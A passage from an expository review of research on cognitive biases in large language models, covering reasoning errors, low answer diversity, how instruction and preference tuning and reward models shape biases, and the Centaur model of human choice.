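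|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | 65.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% | 0.8% |
| Google Bard | 59.1% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 21.7% | 44.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |

In some of these errors, the model contradicts itself. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the last door. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. Many people also believe that switching makes no difference, but they don't reach that conclusion by the same reasoning. When Bard was asked which letters to turn over to check a rule about postage, it correctly explained why it needed to turn over two, then named only one.

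The models also sometimes answered the same problem correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Three of the problems came in both a classic version and a version that people find easier. The models generally did better on only one of the easier versions, a problem about an AIDS test. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the classic versions during training.

The category "any other error" is broad, and people also make arithmetic slips and misread questions. No people took these tests alongside the models, but people did answer the new puzzles by Hagendorff and colleagues. On those puzzles, ChatGPT-3.5 made more of these other errors than people did, while ChatGPT-4 made slightly fewer.

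The newer models tested in *OptimismBench* mostly obeyed the conjunction rule, but their probability estimates still often failed a less familiar test of coherence. This combination would be odd in a person who understood probability, but it is less odd in a model whose training data included many copies of the Linda problem, a well-known test of the conjunction rule.

### The same answer a thousand times

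Models' answers also vary less than people's. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology experiments that the Many Labs 2 project had repeated with thousands of people. They ran each experiment about 1,000 times at the model's default level of randomness. In six of the experiments, at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer to a central question.

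| Answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Would travel to save money on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would travel to save the same sum on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |
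| Says that pushing the man off the footbridge is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |

Some uniformity is expected, since repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly than a crowd answering. But Park and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 answer the footbridge question as people of randomly chosen ages, races, religions and levels of education, and it still answered that the push was impermissible in all 982 runs. The model did not represent the minority of people who disagree, and perhaps could not.

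Order effects are harder to reconcile with a single humanlike respondent. GPT-3.5 chose whichever extreme political label came last, so its answer changed from strongly conservative to strongly liberal when the order was reversed. Changing the order also reduced its preference for the uncertain kiss by 46 percentage points. Park and colleagues call this much larger than a typical order effect in people, though they give no human figure.

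The model's other moral answers changed less than its political label. Under either label, its ratings of how much harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter were closer to human conservatives' ratings than to liberals'. This could reflect a stable moral outlook or a habit of rating everything as important, which would look conservative because conservatives tend to give the five considerations more equal weight than liberals do.

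Uniformity can also make a shared bias look stronger than it is. Psychologists often measure an effect as

d = (difference between two averages) / (standard deviation of the answers).

People consider an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even when the coat costs more (d = 0.78). GPT-3.5 showed the same effect with d = 9.25. This larger d does not necessarily mean a stronger bias, because the difference between the averages would be the same as in people if GPT-3.5's answers varied about 12 times less. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's large shift after writing about Putin.

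Simulated people can also be too accurate. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai gave models names such as Ms. Huang and had them answer as those people. When real people are asked questions such as how many bones an adult has, their guesses vary widely. With the same GPT-3.5 version that Park and colleagues used, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same lack of spread, which Aher and colleagues associate with larger models and more tuning.

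An earlier version had reproduced human behaviour quite well in a different task, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The simulated players usually rejected very low offers, as people do, although accepting would have earned them more. The same method therefore found both a close match to human behaviour and a large distortion of it. Knowing the number of bones in the body doesn't suggest that a model has unusual values, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for someone who doesn't know.

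How uniform the answers are depends partly on how researchers run the model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's English answers become more varied when it thinks in another language before answering. Giving the model information about individuals also helps. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans based on what they had said about themselves. But in ordinary use, answers are still too uniform, as *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* showed with eight reasoning models.

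Because people disagree, a model that gives the same answer every time may express the views of only some of the millions of writers it learned from. Its consistency does not show that it has no values, since a person with firm moral views also answers consistently.

### What a damaging bias would look like

These errors are strong evidence against the view that language models generally think as people do. The narrower claim that models inherited some human values could be true even if they make many such errors. Someone reading in a second language makes mistakes that native speakers don't, but may judge a case the same way once they understand it. A model could likewise share some human processes and have its own faults in reading a question or producing an answer.

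A non-human bias would weaken the narrower claim if it changed which outcome a model favoured and persisted when the format changed. For example, a model might favour one patient over another because of a detail that doesn't sway people, such as the day of the week. If the effect remained with the options in either order, with or without letter labels, and when the model answered in its own words, a misreading of the format could not explain it, and the model would be giving weight to something that people ignore.

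Few of the results meet both conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for a letter largely disappeared when the letters were removed, and the cipher has only one right answer, so it doesn't involve a preference between outcomes. GPT-3.5's willingness to travel for a discount persisted when the order changed, but the model lacked a human bias rather than having one of its own, because it treated equal savings equally, which people fail to do.

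Malberg and colleagues found that models tend to sell falling assets. This tendency is a better candidate because it concerns a real choice and the researchers varied the order of the options. But if it comes from investment advice, the models learned it from people. Models' preference for descriptions written by other models is another candidate, but it may only be a matter of style.

Anyone who dismisses non-human errors as problems of format has to apply the same standard to humanlike ones. By that standard, GPT-4o's distinction between the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem is fairly good evidence, because it persisted after rewording. The omission rates in OMIT and the kind of Moral Machine scores that Oh and Demberg questioned are weaker evidence.

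## Training experiments on where the biases come from

Most of the studies so far tested finished models, so they could rarely distinguish the effects of the original training text from those of later tuning. Some researchers have instead changed one part of the training and kept the tests the same, as Hu and colleagues did when they trained models on partisan posts. For errors of choice and reasoning, these experiments seem at first to conflict, because some point to tuning as the source of the biases and others to the base model.

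### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested base models and their tuned counterparts for belief bias and two biases of choice. One of the latter is the certainty effect, an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment version multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80 percent chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. People tend to choose the $4,000 in the first version and the $3,000 in the second. Under the standard theory of rational choice, even someone who dislikes risk should pick the same prize both times, because the ratio between the two chances is the same.

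The other is the decoy effect, in which adding an option that nobody should want changes how people choose between two others. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. A third phone that costs $400 and has a rating of 50 is worse than the second on both price and quality, but has a higher rating than the first. Adding it tends to make people choose the second phone more often.

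For these two biases, the score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chose the option people tend towards, minus the same share for control prompts. The belief scores compare a model's judgments of arguments about real things with its judgments of arguments about invented ones. A positive score means the model's bias runs in the same direction as people's. In the GPT-3 family, davinci-002 had received instruction tuning, and davinci-003 had received both instruction tuning and preference tuning.

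| Bias | GPT-3 base → davinci-002 → davinci-003 | T5 base → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy next to the cheaper item | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
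| Decoy next to the dearer item | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in all three model families, though the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. The GPT-3 base model nearly always chose the last option, so its negative scores reflect a preference for that position. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive item almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that rate.

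The T5 and Mistral comparisons give the clearest evidence about the effect of instruction tuning, because it is the known difference between the models in each pair. OpenAI has not published all the differences among its three models.

A score near zero can mean that a base model has no bias, or that it did not treat the prompt as a question to answer. In early trials, the base models kept producing more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities these models gave to each possible answer. They let the tuned models write out their answers. A model may also lack the ability a bias depends on. For example, it must be able to follow a choice between two gambles before it can show a preference for the safer one. In the GPT-3 family, belief bias rose with accuracy on the logic problems, much as intuitive errors on the bat-and-ball problems rose with ability in the experiment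 by Hagendorff and colleagues. GPT-4 was more accurate than davinci-003, at 84 percent, and showed less belief bias.

To help the models with the format, the researchers put a few arbitrary choices before the question, such as one between a white shirt and a black shirt. Most base models still had low scores. But the certainty effect in Mistral's base model rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. That base model apparently had the tendency already and needed only examples of how to respond. Using a different measure, Lampinen and colleagues had also found belief bias in base models and no consistent effect of instruction tuning. So tuning made these biases much easier to see but did not necessarily create them.

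### The chat version of Llama 3.1

The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues made a similar comparison for omission bias and the yes–no bias. According to Dolan, they tested three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, one tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not.

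For omission bias, this result counts against both the value-transmission and the text-regularity explanations. Here too, the base model may not have understood the task, but that objection is weaker for Centaur, which had a lot of practice choosing answers in experiments. Centaur had also learned from human decisions, so training a model to imitate human choices does not automatically give it a strong preference for inaction.

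The comparison covers one model family from 2024 and starts from a single base model, so it cannot show whether chat tuning would affect another base model differently. It also does not separate instruction tuning from preference tuning.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They chose them partly because the developers had published the training data and methods, and partly because tuning had moved some of the models' biases in opposite directions. In the table above, all three of T5's certainty and belief scores rose after tuning. OLMo's certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and its belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32; the negative scores mean that these biases reversed. Its belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

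These differences could have come from the base models or from the instruction data. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues separated the two causes by a method they call cross-tuning:

1. They tuned each base model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other model's data, which gave four combinations.
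2. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This made 12 tuned models.
3. They tested each model for 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, and treated its 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions.
4. They measured whether the points lay closer together when the models shared a base model or when they shared instruction data.

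To reduce the computation needed, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model (a technique called LoRA) and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

Changing only the random seed noticeably changed the bias scores. The three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status-quo bias. Their framing scores varied less, at 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. When the researchers averaged the scores across seeds, they correlated at 0.49 with those of the developers' own tuned OLMo and at 0.59 with those of Flan-T5. However, some large biases mostly disappeared in the retrained models. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status-quo bias, while its three retrained counterparts averaged 0.19. A single tuned model's score on one bias is therefore an unreliable measure of its training data's effect, which is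 also a reason for caution about individual scores in the large test batteries.

To compare the groupings, the researchers used the silhouette, a measure of how well groups of points separate. For each model,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other models in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model was statistically distinguishable from chance.

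The models grouped more by base model than by instruction data, but not strongly by either. Pairs with different base models were on average about 12 percent further apart than pairs with the same one. For instruction data, the difference was about 4 percent. When the researchers scored each scenario separately instead of averaging the scores for each bias, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for instruction data, both above chance.

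Individual biases make the pattern easier to see. The table gives averages over the three seeds for four biases that illustrate different outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

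The first three biases depended on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Belief bias was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models, though only slightly. Loss aversion depended on the instruction data instead. It was positive in all six models tuned on Tulu-2 and negative in five of the six tuned on Flan. The overall result averages over biases that differ in this way, and many of the 32 biases were close to zero in every combination of base model and instruction data.

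### How both findings can be true

The earlier study by Itzhak's group tested whether models are more biased after tuning, and the later one examined why tuned models differ from each other. The results for belief bias on valid arguments bear on both questions. Before tuning, neither OLMo (0.04) nor T5 (−0.03) had a visible bias. After tuning on the same Flan data, they averaged −0.23 and +0.10, so tuning brought out a bias in both, and its direction depended on the base model.

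Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias, which a model acquires in its first stage of training and which tuning then makes visible. The idea fits their results and the behaviour of Mistral's base model, but nobody measured a latent bias directly. The base model might also shape the outcome without having a latent bias. If one base model handles long prompts or percentages better than another, the same tuning would leave the two with different errors.

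The experiment also doesn't show that human text is the source of the biases. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and training task, since OLMo learned to continue a text and T5 learned to fill in missing passages. Any of these differences could explain the grouping. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train one architecture from scratch on different collections of writing and then tune all the copies in the same way. Itzhak's team considered this too expensive.

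They did repeat the analysis on six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which are closer in size and design. The silhouettes were similar to the earlier ones, at 0.096 for base models and 0.014 for instruction data. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible division would arise by chance one time in ten.

The reversed scores are also hard to explain by any simple account of inheritance. OLMo and T5 both learned mainly from writing by people, yet the same tuning gave them belief biases in opposite directions. Exposure to human writing in general would have pushed both the same way, so if text was responsible, the particular selection of text must have mattered, or what each model learned from it.

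### Reward models that keep the leanings of their starting model

Reasoning errors are only indirect evidence about values. Reward models, which predict raters' preferences during preference tuning, give more direct evidence because they score how good a response is. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to produce a score instead of text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used a dictionary compiled by psychologists to pick out words about agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others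 ("love", "friends").

Across 27 such questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing ever, which makes it less likely that each family scores certain words highly whatever the question. The difference was moderate, and both families ranked communion words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

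Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models from which such reward models start. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B had the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words, and so did the base versions. To find which single words most distinguished the two families, the researchers calculated

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

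where p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would ever say. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.6 and Gemma 0.2, the score is 0.44. For the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens in the comparison between the two small models. "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

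The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical settings and identical data about which answers people preferred. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, they tried between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset most of the difference. That many comparisons did not close the gap between reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. In another team's reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

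This is good evidence that a leaning from the first stage of training can survive later training on people's preferences. It is weaker evidence about inherited human values, because it compares two families of models that both learned largely from human writing, and so can't show which is closer to people. One-word answers are also a narrow measure. A model that puts "freedom" above "love" may have absorbed how certain kinds of writers complete such sentences, and it might weigh the two just as other models do when advising someone on whether to move away from their family.

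### How raters could amplify a bias

Omission bias was stronger in the models that Cheung and colleagues tested than in people. Imitation alone does not easily explain this, but preference tuning can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the model that preference tuning aims at:

P(answer after tuning) ∝ P(answer before tuning) × exp(β × reward),

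where β sets how strongly the reward counts against staying close to the original model. In the standard method, the reward model learns scores such that exp(reward of A − reward of B) equals the odds that a rater prefers A to B. For a choice between two answers, it follows that

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (odds that a rater prefers A)^β.

Suppose a model is evenly split between advising action and advising inaction, and raters prefer the advice not to act 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, the tuned model advises inaction 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. If β is 5, it does so 88 percent of the time, and if β is 10, 98 percent. A slight and perhaps reasonable preference for caution among raters can therefore produce a model that almost always advises inaction.

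The preference in the formula could come from the raters or from the company's guidelines, under which raters may have to mark down advice that might cause harm. It could also come from the reward model. If the reward model keeps a bias from its starting model, it will pass that bias on to the language model it helps to tune. So a bias that tuning amplifies may still have come from the text the starting model was trained on.

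Raters could also approve inconsistent answers unintentionally. A rater who sees only one answer, advising a caller to stay on the phone, cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had ended differently. Dolan quotes Maximilian Maier, a researcher on Cheung's team, as concluding that people's ratings are not enough to detect such biases and that developers also need the kind of consistency tests psychologists use. Maier thinks the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

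Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 versions supports the general claim that chat tuning causes the biases. So does the GPT-3 family, where the certainty effect rose from 0.24 in davinci-002 to 0.67 in davinci-003, the version with preference tuning, while belief bias on valid arguments barely changed. But OpenAI may have changed other things between those versions, and neither comparison included the raters' own choices. To show that raters were the cause, researchers would need to give them the same gambles and dilemmas and check whether stronger preferences among the raters led to stronger biases in the model.

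Preference tuning does not amplify every human bias. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than their base models to the changes in wording that sway people. The formula amplifies whatever the reward favours, so it would predict this result if raters had no preference for answers that follow a leading question, or preferred answers that resist it.

### Human distortions of probability in the training method

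A human bias could also enter through the training algorithm. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choices under risk, combines loss aversion with the idea that people judge outcomes from a reference point, which also underlies their explanation of the disease problem. In a 1992 study of gambles, the typical person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that two common methods of preference tuning, DPO and PPO, have a related structure. Both compare how much more probable an answer has become with a reference point, then convert the difference into a training signal using functions that share features such as loss aversion with prospect theory's model of people. The paper's formal definition of this structure is looser than the comparison suggests, since a function can meet it without becoming less sensitive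 as gains and losses grow, as people do.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, extended the argument to the way people perceive probability. In prospect theory, a person treats a chance a of winning a single prize as if it were

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is below 1 for most people. With γ = 0.6, a 1 percent chance counts as about 6 percent and an 80 percent chance as about 60 percent. When there are several possible prizes, people overweight the extreme ones and underweight the ordinary ones.

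PPO and the newer GRPO use a step called clipping, which its inventors added to keep training stable. At each update, the algorithm compares a token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 20 percent more probable, clipping removes the reward for raising it further. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a special case of a procedure that selects tokens to imitate how humans distort probabilities. They conclude that PPO and GRPO work well partly because these methods already resemble human perception.

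The proof assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's possible outputs in the same way as they misjudge the odds in gambles for money, which nobody has tested. Liu and colleagues adopt this assumption because measuring people's perceptions of so many outputs isn't feasible. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this part of prospect theory out of their 2024 paper, arguing that people never see the full range of what a model might say.

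The practical results are better supported. The researchers deliberately built the distortion into several training methods by limiting changes in probability more tightly in one direction than the other and by updating the comparison copy more often. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that a model tuned on a fixed set of answers with the usual method beat GPT-4 Turbo in just over 15 percent of comparisons, while one tuned with the new method did so in roughly 25 percent. That matched an approach that needs more computation because the model keeps generating new answers during training. The new method also worked for mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and human perception plays no part, so the benefit may come from steadier training rather than a likeness to human psychology. The article also presents prospect theory as only one possible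 explanation.

Even if the explanation is right, the distortion affects how much each token counts during training, which is different from how the finished model treats risk. A model can learn from a skewed sample of tokens and still treat a 1 percent chance in a gamble as 1 percent. The reported gains are in following instructions and solving mathematics problems, so they aren't evidence that clipping caused davinci-003's strong certainty effect, even though preference tuning often uses PPO.

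## Whether similar answers come from similar processes

We can know which stage of training produces a bias without knowing how the finished model arrives at a biased answer. A model could reach the same wrong answer as a person by quite different steps, and their agreement on one problem would then be a poor guide to how the model will judge the next one.

### Two procedures with the same result

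Suppose someone believes that about 35 percent of United Nations members are African countries. After seeing the number 10 on a wheel of fortune she answers 25, and after seeing 65 she answers 47. These answers are close to the medians in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. She could have reached them by adjusting, which means starting from the number on the wheel, moving towards 35 and stopping after 60 percent of the distance. She could also have reached them by averaging, if she took the number for a weak hint and gave it 40 percent of the weight. Both procedures compute

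estimate = 0.6 × own belief + 0.4 × number on the wheel,

so they give identical answers whatever the wheel shows.

People may give estimates close to a number spun on a wheel because they start from it and stop adjusting too early, or because they take it as a hint about the answer. Changing the conditions would distinguish these two processes. More time should help someone who stops adjusting too early, but it gives someone who trusts the number no reason to ignore it. Proof that the wheel is random should do more for someone who trusts the number than for someone who stops adjusting too early.

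Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output by the mental process that produces the same output in people. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by different mechanisms. They ask whether the machine's steps match a person's at some suitable level of description, such as "start from the number and adjust". They don't require an exact copy of the mind, since only another person could be one.

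### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

The most ambitious attempt to match human answers is Centaur, which lacked a strong omission bias in the comparison of Llama versions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, their collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, so that one document contained the instructions and a participant's whole session, choice by choice. They trained the model to predict only the choices, not the other words. Training adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

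Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with untuned Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists designed for particular kinds of experiment.

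| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the person's actual choice, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

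The other three rows come from experiments outside Psych-101. For the new cover story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a game about finding treasure. Binz and colleagues deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data, so the logical reasoning row is the hardest test of whether Centaur generalises. But Centaur's improvement over Llama in that row may not mean much. If each question had five options, as questions from the Law School Admission Test usually do, giving every option the same probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

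Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play three games in which its own choices were fed back to it. One was the horizon task, in which players decide when to try the option they know less about. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did.

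The brain comparison used scans of 94 people playing the treasure game. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each person and brain region, the researchers used two blocks of scans to fit a linear formula that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's activations, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. In another dataset, of five people reading sentences, tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 when the researchers pooled all layers, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

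Such correlations are weak evidence of a shared process. Brain activity and a model's activations both change when a player wins a reward or reaches a new stage of the game, so a formula can link them even if the brain and the model use that information differently. Da Pelo and colleagues raise a similar objection and report that models without Centaur's tuning can also align closely with brain recordings. They also found that, in some comparisons, models given only a description of the treasure game predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

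### What Centaur's predictions rely on

Some of Centaur's advantage may come from the record of each participant's earlier choices. Suppose a player repeats the previous choice 90 percent of the time. A model that predicts from this habit alone, with no information about rewards or rules, scores −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33, far better than guessing. Centaur's input includes a participant's whole history, so it can pick up such habits. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everyone, although psychologists usually fit these models to individuals.

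Xie and Zhu tested this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it underperformed without the choice history.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University ran related tests on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions in one version, deleted everything except the choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J in a third. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it saw only the choices. It did best with the original prompts, so it made some use of the text they had removed.

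The researchers conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, not to obey instructions. If the record shows a participant choosing other letters despite the order, the best prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring it. The results from prompts containing only the participants' choices are harder to dismiss, because a model can hardly be simulating how someone reasons about a task its prompt leaves out.

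If Centaur relies heavily on people's past choices, it should do poorly when it has to produce those choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues tested this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) with a game in which one option pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the two swap after 50 rounds. People switch to the better option several rounds after the swap. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less than Llama and in some runs never switched.

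Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur a card-sorting test from outside its training data, in which the player must notice that the sorting rule has changed. Centaur made substantially more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

Namazova and colleagues' results on the horizon task conflict with those of Binz and colleagues. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues did not find this effect in Centaur. The teams used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimate of how much each player valued new information. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option as the rounds ran out. A model could match people's totals without matching the timing of their choices.

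### Superhuman memory

Another test is whether a model shares human limits, because a model that remembers as people do should also forget as they do. *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025) quotes a report in *Science* on tests by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. In these tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. It could also give response times of one millisecond.

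The memory result bears on the shared-constraint explanation. People make some errors because they can't keep enough in mind at once. Centaur has access to its whole prompt every time it produces a word, so if it makes the same errors, they must have a different cause. It may have learned the pattern from people who have the limit. The response times are weaker evidence, since Centaur presumably generated them as numbers instead of taking that long to respond.

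Bowers's criticism goes beyond these tests. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model with human limits might explain nothing, because successful prediction is not explanation. Binz partly agreed when The New York Times (2025) put a similar objection to him. He said Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that the Centaur team had not answered questions about the Zhejiang tests by the time of publication.

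Binz and colleagues had already given an example of how prediction could help explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. A formula based on this rule predicted the choices less accurately than Centaur.

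The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. People had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised formula that weighed the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Centaur was useful here whether or not it thinks like a person, because its predictions helped the researchers find a pattern that the first formula had missed. The revised formula is a possible explanation of that pattern that others can test.

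### Tracing anchoring to parts of the prompt

Other researchers have tried to trace a biased answer to its causes. In *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025), the possible causes are parts of the prompt, and the subjects are six small, older models, among them GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The method has four steps:

1. Divide an anchoring question into a scene (such as a wheel landing on a number), a question about whether the true percentage is higher or lower, a request for an estimate, and the anchor number itself.
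2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each answer from 0% to 100%, and use these probabilities to work out its average estimate.
3. Delete the four parts in every combination, which gives 16 versions of the prompt, and calculate the probabilities again.
4. For each answer, average the change in log-probability that comes from adding the number to each of the eight combinations of the other parts.

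The result of the last step is called a Banzhaf value:

B = ⅛ × sum of [log P(answer, with the number) − log P(answer, without it)].

Higher anchors usually raised the models' estimates. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference in estimates across the six models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, though the questions differed. The Banzhaf values changed less consistently with the anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often raised the estimate while lowering the average Banzhaf value.

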